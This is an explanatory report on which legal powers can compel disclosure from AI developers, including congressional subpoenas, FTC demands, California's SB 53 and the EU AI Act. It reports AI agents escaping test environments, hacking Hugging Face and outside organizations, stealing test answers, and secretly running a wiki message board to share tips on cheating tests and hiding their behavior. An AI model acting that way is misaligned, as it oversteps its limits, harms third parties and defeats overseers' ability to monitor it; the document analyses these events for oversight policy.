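# Which legal tools can compel information from AI developers, and who controls them

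## What an AI developer can be made to disclose

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but it has older powers to demand information from businesses in general. Committees of Congress can issue subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, can make companies answer written questions. The President can gather information about industry under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. Inspectors general, who are internal investigators at federal agencies, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can examine what those agencies buy from AI companies. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the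 public to describe their business and risks. State attorneys general can investigate under their own states' laws.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company could not tell whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring how well they could hack, with the usual safeguards off, when they got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 26, explains that most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended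 to release. It also reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not grasped what this meant.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported on July 30 that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find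 four models*, a search of about 481 million transcripts had brought the count to four by September, including one case from January that went unnoticed until August. On August 5, Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models.

The public and Congress knew most of this because the companies chose to publish it. In August, The Next Web said in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that no regulator had caught any of the incidents and that lawmakers' questions all rested on the companies' own blog posts. That was nearly right, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI did, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model in its own testing on August 4, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

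No US law required OpenAI to disclose an incident that became public in September. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that, from May, OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki for programmers into a message board where they swapped tips on cheating at tests and hiding their behavior. Two outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits there while searching the web for stray agents. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story ran, and that the company argued the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

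Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had not detected, which suggests that companies sometimes disclose more than what is about to come out anyway. But the wiki case shows that a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had already pointed out in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how many other incidents had gone unmentioned.

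### What outsiders want to know

In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed information that was missing about the incidents themselves: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. OpenAI's August report supplied much of this information, but the assessment of OpenAI's own conduct was left largely to OpenAI. The company had let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behavior, but Mission Local reported that they agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated.

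The rest is information that would be useful before anything goes wrong. Governments would like to know which large training runs are under way, since these show what is coming some months ahead. They would also like the results of safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Finally, they want to know how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 asked developers for all three kinds of information, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

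Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to examine, and arguably matter more. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies use AI to speed up their own AI research. A reporting rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not cover internal use before then, and would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

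### Four ways of obtaining it

The simplest way to get information from an AI developer is a voluntary request, a letter or invitation that the recipient may lawfully ignore. Members of the minority party in Congress have only this tool, since they cannot issue subpoenas. Requests are quick and inexpensive, and a company that wants to look cooperative may answer at length, but it chooses which questions to answer. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, said that OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of cases like Hugging Face. The European Commission, which can rely on a legal duty to report, received a report on the German wiki, though Nolan notes that the Commission would not say when.

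Legally compulsory one-off demands include subpoenas and two FTC instruments: the civil investigative demand, which the FTC uses to investigate a possible violation of law, and the 6(b) order, which makes a company answer questions for a study even if the FTC doesn't suspect wrongdoing. The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic belongs in this category. Such demands can obtain internal messages and sworn testimony, but someone has to know enough to send one. Nobody outside OpenAI could have subpoenaed records about the German wiki in June, because nobody outside knew there was anything to ask about.

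A standing reporting duty requires a company to report at fixed intervals or after certain events, without a fresh demand each time. Executive Order 14110 called for reports "on an ongoing basis". LawAI considered this unusual because earlier surveys under the Defense Production Act had each covered an industry at a single point in time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a current example of a standing duty. Under the statute's text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity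 Integration Center* page.

Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit this and only where the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". The office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair defense, and a wider duty would cost companies more. Still, Arnold and Llerena seem right that the law has the order backwards, because a developer must judge how dangerous an incident was before reporting it, when the report is supposed to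 help others judge. Even OpenAI asked for stronger rules in August, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty. It obliges developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but its drafters defined that term before they added rules for general-purpose models, and read literally, the definition leaves out many cyberattacks. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the company did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.

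Public disclosure reaches people who may never see a report made to an agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the public gets only aggregated information once a year. Companies that lose personal data to hackers must tell the people affected, but no American law requires comparable notice when a model escapes its test environment. Confidentiality has advantages, because a full account of a break-in can help the next attacker, and companies speak more freely when competitors cannot listen. But outside experts cannot check a confidential account. Many of the best questions about Hugging Face came from researchers, some of them employees of rival companies, who were working from what OpenAI had published.

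Private lawsuits can also compel disclosure, but here the parties and the judge control it. During discovery, a stage of a civil case, each side can demand documents from the other that bear on the claims. A judge settles disputes over scope and can keep sensitive material under seal. The documents may be very revealing, but the parties choose their requests to win the case, and a settlement can end discovery at any time.

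### The limits on a demand

Agencies do not need a judge's permission to send a subpoena. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* (2006), the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, requires only that a subpoena be reasonable. The meaning of "reasonable" here comes mostly from two old Supreme Court cases.

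In *Oklahoma Press* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give records to a federal official enforcing wage law, arguing that he first had to prove the law covered them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. According to law.co's summary of the opinion, part of an investigation's purpose is to find out whether the law applies, and a court need only check that the subpoena is legally authorized, seeks relevant material and is not unreasonably broad. *Morton Salt* (1950) concerned an FTC order for reports from salt producers. The Court asked whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, whether the demand was "not too indefinite" and whether the information was "reasonably relevant". It added that a company that finds an order too burdensome should first seek better terms from the agency.

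These are easy tests for an agency to pass. If the inquiry concerns something the agency may investigate, such as deceptive claims to consumers, an AI developer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that Congress was not thinking of AI when it wrote the statute. The developer has a better chance if it objects that the demand is too burdensome. For example, a court might narrow a demand for every test transcript if the company holds hundreds of millions of them.

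Attorney-client privilege shields confidential communications with lawyers made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company that has its lawyers investigate an incident may therefore be able to withhold their memos but not the system logs. Trade secrecy seldom excuses a company from giving information to an agency. It mainly affects what the agency may do with the information afterwards.

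The First Amendment has become more important since April 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a nonprofit's donor information and argued that the subpoena could not deter anybody because it had no force until a court ordered compliance. The justices unanimously rejected this argument. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that they saw the harm to donors' freedom of association as beginning when the demand arrives. Recipients who claim this harm can therefore go to federal court without waiting for a state court to act. Barnes & Thornburg stress that the ruling did not decide whether the subpoena was valid.

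It is uncertain how much this ruling helps AI developers. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) treats it as a potentially powerful tool against civil investigative demands too, especially where they burden speech or association. But security logs differ from donor lists, and a developer would have to show that disclosing its logs causes a comparable injury. A demand for records of its dealings with advocacy groups would be more like a demand for donor lists. It is also unsettled whether model software counts as protected speech, a question that Mark and Scher (2025) examine in *Governing AI R&D* in connection with limits on releasing models.

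New Jersey's argument did rest on the sound premise that an agency cannot enforce most demands for information by itself. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a court for an order, and the serious penalties usually begin when the company disobeys the court. Congress is in a similar position. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) explains that Congress can hold a witness in contempt, but its own power to detain people has long gone unused, and in practice it depends on the Justice Department to prosecute or on a judge to order compliance. Both routes take time, which a company can use to bargain, and many disputes end with a narrower demand and no ruling.

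### Six questions for comparing the tools

The powers differ in ways that their legal names do not reveal. Six questions bring the differences out:

- Who can start the demand?
- Whom does it reach?
- What does it yield?
- Who sees the result?
- What happens to a company that refuses?
- What does a change of party do to it?

A major advantage of SB 53 is that developers must report incidents without an official having to ask, but the developer makes the first judgment about whether an incident qualifies. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and LawAI notes that public data do not establish whether the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion exceeded that threshold. An incident report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" account of it, and whether it arose from the company's own internal use of a model. The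 law does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to require a follow-up report. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments that a developer chooses to carry out, so a developer that examines its own risks less thoroughly has less to report. State officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the law firm O'Melveny notes that the state's attorney general is responsible for pursuing it.

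SB 53 is comparatively well protected from changes of political control in Washington. As a state statute, it stays in force under a new President or congressional majority unless Congress passes a law that overrides it. A committee subpoena is far more vulnerable because the majority party decides whether to issue it and whether to press for enforcement, and an election can give both decisions to the other party. An executive order lasts only until a President revokes it.

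## The House Judiciary Committee's subpoenas to OpenAI, 2025–2026

On November 5, 2025, Representative Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI for its correspondence with foreign regulators. He believed that European and other governments were using their laws to limit what Americans can say online. Jordan needed no vote to issue the subpoena. It helps show what a committee can demand from a leading AI developer and what it can do if the company refuses, although it had little to do with the dangers of AI.

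### Sixteen letters and ten subpoenas

Jordan had first written to AI companies in March 2025, when he sent letters to sixteen technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He suspected that the Biden administration had used its policies against "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" to press them into censoring their models. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, he asked for five years of documents, up to President Biden's last day in office, about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of anything that goes into or comes out of an AI model. The request covered the companies' communications with the administration and with third parties, as well as their staff's discussions of those communications.

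These demands to sixteen AI companies were letters, though Engadget and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called them subpoenas. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* calls them letters in summarizing the committee's announcement. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index of its correspondence, also lists them without the label "subpoena" that it gives to other demands from the same weeks. The mistake was easy to make because Jordan had subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier about its dealings with the Biden-Harris administration. Any of the sixteen companies could lawfully have ignored the letters. The index runs to July 2026, with some gaps, and shows no later subpoena to them on this subject, so they probably decided for themselves how much to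 hand over.

Jordan's subpoena to OpenAI came from a separate inquiry into foreign censorship. In late February 2025 he subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. Reddit followed in April and OpenAI in November, according to a footnote in the House Judiciary Committee's staff report *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). In this inquiry Jordan issued subpoenas without first asking for voluntary cooperation, and his reason was unusual. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) says that companies needed subpoenas to disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". A company that volunteers a regulator's emails may anger the regulator or break a promise of confidentiality, but under subpoena it can say that it had no choice. Some recipients may have welcomed the subpoenas, since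 Meta had recently said that it needed the US government's support to resist foreign censorship.

Jordan told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted the company's communications with foreign governments about its compliance with "foreign censorship laws", according to Brussels Signal's *‘Regulatory imperialism’* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) adds that he had the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil in mind. TikTok's subpoena also covered staff's internal messages about what foreign governments had told them, and OpenAI's was probably similar.

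Jordan was most concerned about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content and puts extra duties on the largest services. The European Commission did not add ChatGPT to that group until August 31, 2026, and then as a search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), although MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) had already described it as one of these services. OpenAI therefore probably had much less of this correspondence in November 2025 than the big social media companies did.

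On March 16, 2026, Jordan wrote to all ten companies again, addressing X's letter to xAI, which had taken over X. Politico had reported that the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act were moving their conversations to an encrypted app and setting messages to auto-delete. In the letter to TikTok, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) stressed that its subpoena was "continuing in nature" and that the company had to save and hand over such messages too. A continuing subpoena works a little like a standing reporting duty. If OpenAI exchanged messages with the Commission in the summer of 2026 about the coming decision on ChatGPT, the subpoena would cover them, even though they were written after it arrived.

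It is unclear what OpenAI handed over. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) gives only a combined figure of "thousands" of documents from the companies. The staff report of February 2026 has 302 exhibits, a large share of them from TikTok, and none of the exhibit titles mentions OpenAI. An earlier report by the House Judiciary Committee (2025) came out in July 2025, before OpenAI received its subpoena. OpenAI may have produced documents that the committee has not published, or it may have had little to produce.

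The exhibits include emails and a meeting record from Spotify, which was not one of the ten. Jordan had written to Spotify's president in July 2025, and the letter was apparently enough to obtain them. This is a reason for caution in judging the subpoena's strength by the thousands of documents produced. Several of these companies also shared Jordan's dislike of European rules, and the response of a company that wants to cooperate is little evidence of how a developer with something to hide would respond.

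Companies also lose control of the information they hand over. Committee staff, for example, published internal emails among Google employees. The Constitution largely shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their official reports, so a developer that handed over test results or details of a security weakness would depend on the committee to keep them private.

### The Oversight Committee's letter to Sam Altman

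Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, approached OpenAI more gently. On May 8, 2026, he wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest, concerned that executives might use money from nonprofits to raise the value of companies in which they hold a stake. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Comer asked for a briefing and for all documents since 2015 about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and the board committee that reviews such conflicts. He set a deadline of May 22.

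Comer reminded Altman that House rules let his committee investigate "any matter" at "any time". But he called his demand a request and neither attached nor threatened a subpoena.

Even so, a chair's letter is harder to ignore than one from the minority party, because the chair can follow it with a subpoena. Jordan wrote to eight health insurers in December 2025 and subpoenaed them eight weeks later, on the ground that they had not fully complied with the committee's "voluntary process" (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairmen Jordan, Fitzgerald, and Van Drew Subpoena Insurance Providers*, 2026).

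### What makes a subpoena valid

The Constitution does not mention congressional subpoenas, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that the power to issue them is part of the power to make laws. A Senate committee was investigating why former attorney general Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted people involved in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. It wanted evidence from his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally refused to appear, and the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that legislators need information, that people often do not volunteer it, and that judges should presume a proper purpose when Congress could pass a law on the subject.

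An inquiry into AI developers easily meets this test, because Congress could pass laws on security testing, incident reports or the protection of model weights. A committee does not need to have a bill ready before it asks questions.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited the power. John Watkins, a union organizer, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his past cooperation with Communists but would not name people who had since left the movement. The Court threw out his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating, so Watkins could not judge whether its questions were relevant. Chief Justice Earl Warren also wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". Committees have learned to state their purpose in writing. Comer promised Altman that the results would "inform potential legislative actions", and The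 Washington Times (2025) quotes Jordan's subpoena letters as seeking documents "to develop effective legislation".

A stricter test applies when a committee seeks a President's own information. In 2019 House committees subpoenaed President Trump's accounting firm, Mazars, and two of his banks for his personal financial records. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider whether the committees could get what they needed elsewhere, whether they had asked for too much, how well they had explained their legislative purpose, and how heavily the demand would burden the President. The Court worried that one branch of government might harass another. An AI developer cannot use this test to protect its own business records, though it might matter if a committee asked a developer for a President's conversations with a chatbot. The Court also repeated that Congress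 may not subpoena anyone to enforce the criminal law.

The committee must also have authority over the subject. House rules give the Judiciary Committee jurisdiction over civil liberties, among other subjects, and it has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. A developer could object that a cyberattack belongs to another committee, but committees' jurisdictions overlap, and the Oversight Committee can take up almost any subject.

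House rules let a committee delegate its subpoena power to the chair, who can then sign subpoenas alone. Most committees, including Judiciary, have done so. Jordan sent a copy of his March 2026 letter to Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, but Raskin could not have stopped it. The House Democrats who sent OpenAI questions in August 2026 had to do so without a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

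Most Senate committees have stricter subpoena rules, which typically require the chair to get either the agreement of the senior minority member or a majority vote of the committee. The main exception is the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose chair can sign a subpoena alone after notifying the minority. A Senate subpoena is therefore usually harder to obtain, but a company would find it harder to dismiss as one politician's project.

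### Why a company usually cannot sue first

The Supreme Court's decision in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) blocks most lawsuits that would let a company challenge a congressional subpoena before it has to choose between obeying and risking punishment. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses for soldiers and supported antiwar newspapers. The group sued the senators, arguing that the subpoena would expose its donors and scare them away. The Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the case completely. Once the Court found that the inquiry was legitimate legislative business, it could not examine whether the senators had bad motives.

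Under *First Choice*, some recipients of a state attorney general's subpoena can challenge it immediately. A developer with the same objection to a congressional subpoena normally has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act against it, and then defend itself.

A developer can partly get around the rule when a committee seeks its records from somebody else, such as a bank or a cloud company, by suing that company to stop it from complying. Trump did this in *Mazars*, suing his accountants and banks instead of the committees. This only helps if the developer hears about the demand in time.

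When negotiating with a committee, a developer can ask for more time, offer a sample of its test records, or let staff read sensitive files without taking copies. It may also claim attorney-client privilege over an internal investigation that its lawyers ran. House committees have long maintained that they can decide whether to respect that privilege, but the Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that subpoena recipients keep it. No court has settled the disagreement, so both sides can use the uncertainty in negotiations.

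### What Congress can do about a refusal

Even when a chair can sign a subpoena alone, House rules require the House to authorize its enforcement, normally by a full-chamber vote to hold the recipient in contempt. A narrow majority may not have the votes, especially if the company has handed over some material. Jordan and two fellow chairs subpoenaed the head of ActBlue, the Democrats' main online fundraising platform, in July 2025. Eleven months later they were still threatening the organization with contempt for what the House Judiciary Committee's *Press Releases* describe as "inadequate compliance".

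**Criminal contempt.** Section 192 of Title 2 of the US Code makes it a crime to willfully defy a congressional subpoena. The penalty is between one month and a year in jail, and a fine of up to $100,000 for an individual. That fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but jail may concern the executive named on the subpoena. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 1961 that acting on a lawyer's advice is no excuse. A conviction punishes the refusal but does not itself force anyone to hand over the documents.

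Under Section 194, after the House votes to hold someone in contempt, the Speaker sends the case to the US attorney in Washington, whose "duty" it is to bring it before a grand jury. The Justice Department has long maintained that it can still decline to prosecute. It prosecuted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, for defying the committee that investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. But it declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, after a referral from the same House. In 2024 it declined to prosecute its own head, Attorney General Merrick Garland. An AI company on good terms with the President would therefore face less risk of prosecution under this statute than other AI companies.

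Congress can instead file a civil suit asking a judge to order compliance, backed by fines that grow every day. The Senate has a statute for this, section 1365 of Title 28, which covers private people and companies but excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity. The Senate used it against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected of helping sex traffickers. The subcommittee subpoenaed him on October 1, 2015. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue, and on August 5, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered Ferrer to comply.

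The House has no statute authorizing it to sue to enforce its subpoenas, so it has to argue that the courts' general power to hear questions of federal law is enough. Trial judges have accepted this argument in suits against executive officials. In August 2019, the House sued Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. An appeals panel rejected the House's argument in August 2020, but the full appeals court later set that decision aside. McGahn testified in June 2021, after a settlement. A private company could not make McGahn's arguments about the President's powers, but it could still use the lack of a statute to slow a case down.

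Each chamber can also use its inherent contempt power to order its own officers to arrest someone and hold them until they comply. The Senate last made serious use of this power in 1934 against William MacCracken, a lawyer for airlines, after clients removed subpoenaed papers from his files. The Supreme Court upheld his punishment the next year. Some House members would prefer to revive the power using fines. In July 2024 the House voted 210–204 against fining Garland $10,000 a day. A daily fine might suit a corporate defendant better than an arrest, but no court has decided whether the House can impose one or how it would collect the money.

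### A refusal from start to finish

No committee responded to the Hugging Face incident by subpoenaing a developer's internal test records. The timing of the cases against Bannon and Backpage gives a rough idea of what would have followed if a House chair had done so and the developer had refused outright.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 3, 2026 | The chair serves the subpoena and asks for the records by August 17. |
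| August 17 | The developer sends written objections and no records. |
| September 16 | The chair has rejected the objections, and the committee votes to recommend contempt. |
| September 29 | The full House votes for contempt and authorizes a civil suit. |
| October 21 | A grand jury indicts the responsible executive, if the Justice Department agrees to prosecute. |
| January 3, 2027 | The House's two-year term ends. |
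| February 17, 2027 | A judge rules in the civil suit, if the case is still alive. |
| June 30, 2027 | A jury reaches a verdict on the executive. |

The dates for the criminal case are based on Bannon's, in which the House vote was followed by an indictment after 22 days and a verdict after nine months. The date of the civil ruling is based on the 141 days between the Senate's vote to sue Ferrer and the judge's order. That estimate is optimistic because the House would also have to defend its right to sue, and the developer could appeal.

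Even on this schedule, the House's term ends six weeks too soon. In 2008, when the House was suing Harriet Miers, President George W. Bush's former counsel, an appeals court wrote that at the end of its term that House would "cease to exist as a legal entity" and its subpoenas would expire. The next House can continue such a case by issuing a new subpoena and authorizing its lawyers to proceed. It did so for the Miers suit in January 2009, but the same party had kept its majority, and a new majority with other priorities can let the case lapse.

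The criminal case could continue, since the executive committed the offense by refusing and the Justice Department runs the prosecution. A person held under inherent contempt would go free when the House's term ended. The Senate is in a better position because it treats itself as a continuing body, with only a third of its seats up for election at a time. Under section 1365, a Senate suit survives the end of a Congress if the Senate or the committee certifies that it still wants the evidence.

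House subpoenas lapse when a new House takes over, so a developer's best strategy against one late in a term is to delay. Jordan himself did not comply when the January 6 committee subpoenaed him in 2022. The House never voted to hold him in contempt, and the subpoena lapsed in January 2023. His subpoena to OpenAI will lapse on January 3, 2027, even if it is "continuing in nature", unless the new House's Judiciary Committee reissues it.

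### Politics and the choice of subject

Critics argue that Jordan chose his subjects for political advantage. Engadget described the March 2025 letters as an attempt to connect "seemingly distant dots" between Biden's policies and censorship by private companies. Platformer saw them as part of a wave of Republican pressure on chatbots whose values seemed too liberal. The list of recipients gives the critics some support. Jordan wrote to Adobe and Nvidia, which do not run platforms for public debate, but not to xAI, which had been building models since 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, was working for President Trump at the time. *Despite Defying His Own Lawful Subpoena*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, counted at least 91 subpoenas by Jordan and accused him of a double standard. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular subpoena lacked a purpose.

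The committee justifies the subpoenas by arguing that foreign rules affect Americans. Its staff argue that large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide because sorting users by country is expensive, intrusive and easy to evade. So if a regulator in Brussels persuades a platform to change its rules, the change also affects what people in Ohio can post. The staff say that most of this regulatory pressure on platforms was secret until the subpoenas, and that Congress needs to understand it to write laws protecting speech.

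The committee's Democrats disputed the July 2025 report's evidence in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The July report claimed that European officials had labeled the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech, but the phrase came from a training scenario in which someone posts a picture of a Muslim woman with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly harasses a 16-year-old girl. The Democrats also noted that platforms had refused most of the removal requests in the report, and that the European law lets companies set different rules for different regions.

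The Republicans' second report, in February 2026, had stronger evidence. It quotes a TikTok document about editing the company's worldwide guidelines to "achieve compliance with the Digital Services Act", and a Google email in which staff felt they had no real choice about joining the Commission's voluntary programs. The TikTok document shows that the law influenced a worldwide policy, though it does not refute the Democrats' point that the company could have written separate rules for Europe. The subpoenas therefore obtained information that Congress could reasonably want, even if Jordan had political reasons for seeking it.

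The courts would not have stopped Jordan in any case. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court held that courts may not examine legislators' motives when an investigation has a valid legislative purpose. The rule is sensible, since almost every congressional investigation helps somebody politically and judges would struggle to decide which ones help too much. But it lets the chair choose the subject. In November 2025, six months before OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, Jordan could have asked the company about dangerous capabilities or security failures, but he asked about European speech rules.

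The subpoenas may also make later inquiries harder. If European Commission officials really did switch to disappearing messages because they feared that Congress would obtain their communications, the subpoenas have reduced the number of records. The Commission also receives incident reports from AI developers under the AI Act, and its staff now have a reason to discuss those reports by phone rather than in writing.

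## Letters from the minority party after the 2026 AI hacking incidents

On August 10, 2026, 29 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman 23 questions about how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Twenty-two of them also sent 17 questions to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the three organizations that Claude models had broken into. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so the Democrats could not issue subpoenas, and either company could lawfully have ignored the letters. Both companies replied, but neither released the records the Democrats most wanted.

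### What the Democrats asked for

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led the effort. In the letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the members asked the company to release its logs of the incident to the public and to answer their questions by August 24. They asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI beforehand, what instructions and scoring incentives the models had, and how the company had classified the models under its safety policy.

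The thirteenth question, probably the most useful, was how many times in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had exceeded its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government, an affected third party or the public. A full answer would have shown whether the Hugging Face break-in was an isolated case.

The letter to Amodei, also from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), repeated this question and added a more technical one. Anthropic had described its incidents as operational failures because its models wrongly believed that their internet access was simulated. The evidence for that belief seemed to be the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had checked by other means, though as Democrats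 in the minority they had no legal power to compel an answer.

On the same day, 19 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer under oath and independent experts would also testify (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). The Speaker does not run committee hearings, but he has a lot of influence over the chairs who do. Johnson had little political reason to hurry, because three days before the letter President Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business" (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*).

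### What the companies answered

Anthropic replied on the deadline and OpenAI a week late. In his follow-up to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the company had mostly pointed him to material already public: a conference talk, its own report of August 26, the reviews by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. He also objected that OpenAI had given its "hand-picked investigators" only six days of supervised access.

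In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but did not describe them or say how many there were. A complete answer would probably have covered the takeover of the German wiki, which the company had not yet acknowledged. OpenAI also did not name any law enforcement body or government agency that it had shared information with about the Hugging Face incident.

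Anthropic's reply contained more new information. According to Casar's follow-up letter (2026), it disclosed that one model had correctly concluded that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also mentioned experiments to test what its models had believed, but gave few results. It did not answer the question about the past year, and Casar wrote that it had failed to answer most of the others fully. He also pressed Anthropic on whether there had been incidents beyond the three, and the company's wider search later brought the count to four.

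Casar described the replies as a critic would, and some of his demands were unreasonable. He wanted both companies to commit to safeguards that "guarantee" no recurrence, which no engineer could honestly promise. The full public logs he demanded might have helped other attackers. But either company could have given a count of past incidents without publishing logs, and neither did.

*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) set a new deadline of September 15, but Casar had no way to penalize a company for missing it. Even a misleading answer would have carried little legal risk. Section 1001 of Title 18 makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, but in Congress it applies mainly to investigations under the authority of a committee or a similar body, and Casar and his colleagues were writing as individual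 members.

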